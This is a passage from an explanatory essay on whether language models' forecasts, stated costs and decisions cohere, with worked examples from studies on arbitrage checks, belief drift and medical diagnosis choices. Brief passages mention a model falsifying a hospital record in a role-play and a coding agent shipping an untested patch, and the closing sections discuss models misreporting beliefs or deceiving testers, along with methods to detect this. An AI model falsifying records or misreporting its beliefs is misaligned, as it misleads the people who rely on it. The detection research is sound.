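log(0.45/0.40) + log(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.01 if it stays dry.

In general, with forecasts f for an event and g for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log(√(f(1−g)) + √((1−f)g)).

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, so this agent is right at the threshold. The sum of the forecasts 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but the guaranteed profit is about 0.057. The sure loss per unit staked, which Andrews proposes as a penalty, is 0.05 in both cases. The second pair is much worse under the logarithmic score because, at least for anyone betting on long odds, 1% differs far more from 11% than 50% does from 60%.

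Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, most of them on 500 sets of questions for each check. Andrews describes the violations as substantial even for models that reason at length. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. For some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation across forecasters was above 0.9, though the team left out forecasters that did worse than guessing. The correlation is useful because consistency can be scored immediately, whereas the accuracy of a forecast about 2028 can't be scored until then.

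### Predictions that drift

A model's beliefs can also be inconsistent over time. If it can predict that it will soon be more confident in an answer, without learning anything unexpected, it should be more confident already. Its current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, a condition called the martingale property.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested this by having models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers still in view. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4. Once it has written A, it gives A a probability of 0.9, and once it has written B, it gives A a probability of 0.5. Its expected probability for A at the next step is

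0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74,

so its belief in A drifts upwards with no new evidence about the question. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.45 at the next step would have averaged 0.6, as the condition requires.

When Llama 3.1 8B answered a commonsense question repeatedly, its answers drifted for roughly the first five and then settled. Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it can't reach immediately. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. Llama answered 78% of the commonsense questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when they took its answer from a long run of repeated answers. Accuracy returned to 78% when they started each run with five answers that the model had given independently. The settled probabilities therefore depend heavily on how the run begins.

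### Whether training repairs the failures

Kim and colleagues also trained models to make their early predictions match their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. The effect on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was mixed. With five starting answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller than with direct questions on all three benchmarks (0.067 versus 0.107 on the commonsense one). With one starting answer, it was larger on two of the three. A model that is always certain of the same wrong answer never drifts, so training against drift alone can't guarantee good calibration.

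Paleka and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to remove inconsistency without retraining. Their program takes a model's answers to several related questions and adjusts them until no trader could profit from them. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks that the program targeted, but not on other checks, and they weren't more accurate. One possible reason is that reducing the combined error of several forecasts can make one of them less accurate. Moving the weather agent's forecasts to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces their combined error, but if it rains, the squared error on the rain forecast alone rises from 0.16 to about 0.20.

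Training on outcomes seems to work better. When Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct forecasts, it became harder to exploit and, as Andrews notes, improved on Paleka's own checks. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate the predictions of a program that reasons by Bayes' rule. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time. After two heads, the program gives a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.25), or about 0.72, that the coin is biased, and predicts a third head with a probability that also rounds to 0.72. Andrews reports that the models applied Bayes' rule poorly before training and much better afterwards, and that the gains carried over to new tasks.

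Both methods give the model information that a consistency penalty does not, either from real events or from a program that already reasons correctly. This probably explains why the model also improves on questions it was not trained on. However, someone has to collect the outcomes or write the program.

### A probability and a decision about the same patient

Coherent probabilities are of little use if they are unrelated to a model's decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a patient's details and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they gave the same details and asked for a decision to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They then tested whether any roughly rational agent who really held the stated beliefs could have made those decisions.

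"Roughly rational" covers a wide range of agents. The agent may have any utilities that depend on its decision and on whether the patient is ill, and it may choose partly at random, as long as it tends towards options with higher expected utility. Yamin and colleagues prove that such an agent could have produced the results if and only if two conditions hold:

- *Sufficiency.* Once we know the stated probability, the decision tells us nothing more about whether the patient is ill.
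- *Monotonicity.* As the stated probability rises, the decisions shift steadily towards those that are relatively better if the patient is ill.

Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of 200 patients, and decides as follows:

| Decision | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the illness | 50 | 30 |
| Rule it out | 150 | 30 |

Since 60 of the 200 patients are ill, the stated 30% is perfectly calibrated. But 60% of the patients diagnosed with the illness have it, compared with 20% of the others. An agent that believed 30% in every case could not have picked out the patients more likely to be ill, whatever its utilities. The decisions contain information missing from the stated probabilities, so sufficiency fails. Using both to predict who is ill reduces the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.18, or about 14%.

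A model would violate monotonicity if it diagnosed the illness in 5% of patients when it stated a 10% probability of illness, in 80% when it stated 40%, and in 30% when it stated 70%. No fixed utilities for the two decisions could explain a diagnosis rate that rises and then falls as the stated probability increases.

The study covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants, with 200 cases of each. All 16 combinations of model and illness failed a statistical test of sufficiency. The size of the failures varied by model:

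| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | 95% interval | Illnesses with clearly monotone decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

Only one combination, Llama on fever, clearly violated monotonicity. In the remaining cases the decisions could have been responding weakly or not at all.

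Yamin and colleagues conclude that the stated probabilities of the strongest models are imperfect but useful summaries of what guides their decisions. That seems fair for GPT-5 with high reasoning, although the intervals overlap too much to rank it above DeepSeek. Rounding may explain some of the failure, since a model that reports both 26% and 34% as 30% leaves out a difference that could still affect its decisions. The two answers also come from separate conversations, so the model may notice a symptom in one and miss it in the other.

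The team also checked whether each model's overall probability of illness matched the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well here, so a model's choices can fit its beliefs even when those beliefs are inconsistent with each other.

### What models say they care about

A model can also misdescribe its aims. If a missed illness is c times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is not an option, an agent should diagnose the illness when its probability p satisfies

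p × c > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/(1 + c).

A model whose stated c is 19 should diagnose the illness at any probability above 5%. If it does so only above 20%, its choices match a c of 4.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, made this comparison for the same four illnesses, with a further cost for deferring. They asked the models for their costs, and separately worked out which costs best explained the decisions. The share of decisions that each set of costs explains is as follows:

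| Model | Costs the model states | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs have an advantage over the stated ones because the team chose them to match the decisions. They also fit easily when a model defers in nearly every case, as some did. Even so, stated costs that explain only a quarter to three fifths of a model's decisions are a poor guide to its behaviour. All the models tended to rate a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

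Telling a model which costs to use usually moved the costs implied by its decisions towards the requested ones, but in some cases the implied costs stopped short, overshot or moved the wrong way. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. A hospital that writes its priorities into a prompt should therefore check the resulting decisions rather than rely on the model's description of its priorities.

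These results come from single answers about hypothetical patients, and an agent working through a long task has more ways to depart from what it says. In a small example of this, the OLMo model recommended the honest hospital entry but falsified it when placed in Dana's role. A fuller test would ask an agent how it ranks speed, cost and accuracy, give it hours of real work in which these conflict, and compare its ranking with what it gave up at each step. The tester would also have to know what the agent believed at each step, as with the coding agent that shipped an untested patch.

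### Choosing and pricing the same gambles

Preferences can conflict even when the question supplies every probability. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet ask a higher price to sell the unlikely one. For example, someone might choose an 80% chance of $5 over a 20% chance of $20, but price the first at $4 and the second at $6. If these prices are what the gambles are worth to them, their preferences form a cycle:

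likely prize ≻ unlikely prize ∼ $6 ≻ $4 ∼ likely prize.

A trader could sell them the unlikely prize for $6, swap it for the likely one, and buy that back for $4.

In a preregistered experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash chose between the gambles in 28 such pairs and priced each gamble, with a separate conversation for the choice and for each price. The choice and the prices conflicted 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. They rarely conflicted when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so the models were able to read and compare the gambles.

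A rate near 50% could just mean that the answers were random. To see how much of the disagreement noise can explain, suppose a model chooses the likely prize in 80% of runs but prices it higher in only 35%. Pairing the runs at random gives a disagreement rate of

0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

However we pair the runs, at least 80% − 35% = 45% must disagree. In the experiment, this minimum was 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. Most of the disagreement was in the same direction as people's. More reasoning therefore removed much of the noise but less of the systematic conflict. The experiment is one person's work in progress, and the models may have been imitating published examples of the effect. Still, a company that uses one prompt to choose between sales leads and another to price them should check that the two agree.

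### Incoherence, a misreported belief or an unstated aim

Suppose a model's stated figures are that a missed illness is 4 times as bad as a false alarm and that a patient has a 10% chance of being ill, but it diagnoses the illness. Those figures imply that it should have ruled the illness out, because 0.1 × 4 is less than 0.9. The model may have failed to act on its belief, or the stated figures may not reflect its real credence or values. The diagnosis would be correct if its real credence were above 20%, or if it really considered a missed illness more than 9 times as bad as a false alarm.

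More decisions of the same kind can't show which of the last two explanations is right, as with April and Autumn, who fund the same research for different reasons. The tests of sufficiency and monotonicity can't either. A model that always states half the probability it believes would pass both, because its stated probabilities still differ whenever its beliefs do, and rise when they rise. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could deceive them.

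A failure of sufficiency is more informative, but it also has more than one explanation. Suppose a model believes that every patient in a group has a 30% chance of being ill, and diagnoses the older ones more readily because it thinks they have more to lose from a missed illness. If the older patients are in fact ill more often, its decisions will help predict who is ill even though it reported its belief honestly. The proof excludes such a model by assuming that its utilities depend only on the decision and whether the patient is ill. Without some such assumption, utilities could explain any decision, as in Shah's construction.

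Asking a model for the same probability several times and averaging its answers reduces random error in the reported probability. Yamin and colleagues' follow-up did this with five repetitions, and the estimated costs changed by less than 2%. Random misreporting is therefore unlikely to explain the follow-up's main results, but averaging can't correct for a model that always understates its probabilities.

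One could also put the model's own probability into the prompt before it decides. If the mismatch disappears, the model may have been failing to use its belief. In the follow-up, agreement rose, reaching 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. But including a probability also made the models less willing to defer, as though they now weighed the outcomes differently. When the team supplied the true probabilities, they could predict how much decisions would improve only after allowing for this change. A prompt meant to correct a belief may therefore also change the model's aims.

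Changing what depends on the illness would better separate a hidden belief from an unstated aim. The tester could let the model choose between winning quiz points if the patient's test comes back positive and winning the same points with a 15% chance in a random draw. A model that really believes the chance of illness is 10% should take the draw, and one that secretly believes it is more than 20% should bet on the test. The model's concern about missing an illness should no longer matter, because the bet doesn't affect the patient's treatment. This works only if the points are worth the same to the model whether or not the patient is ill, and if the model doesn't hide its belief when betting too.

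Developers with access to a model's internal activity can also train a probe, a small program that estimates from that activity whether a statement is true. If the probe's estimate is 25% and the model's stated probability is 10%, that would be evidence of misreporting. But a probe usually learns from labelled examples, so it may detect signs of illness that are present in the model's activity but that the model doesn't use as a belief. To find out which of these methods to trust, researchers could train one model to understate its probabilities and another to put extra weight on missed illnesses, then check whether a tester who doesn't know which is which can tell them apart.
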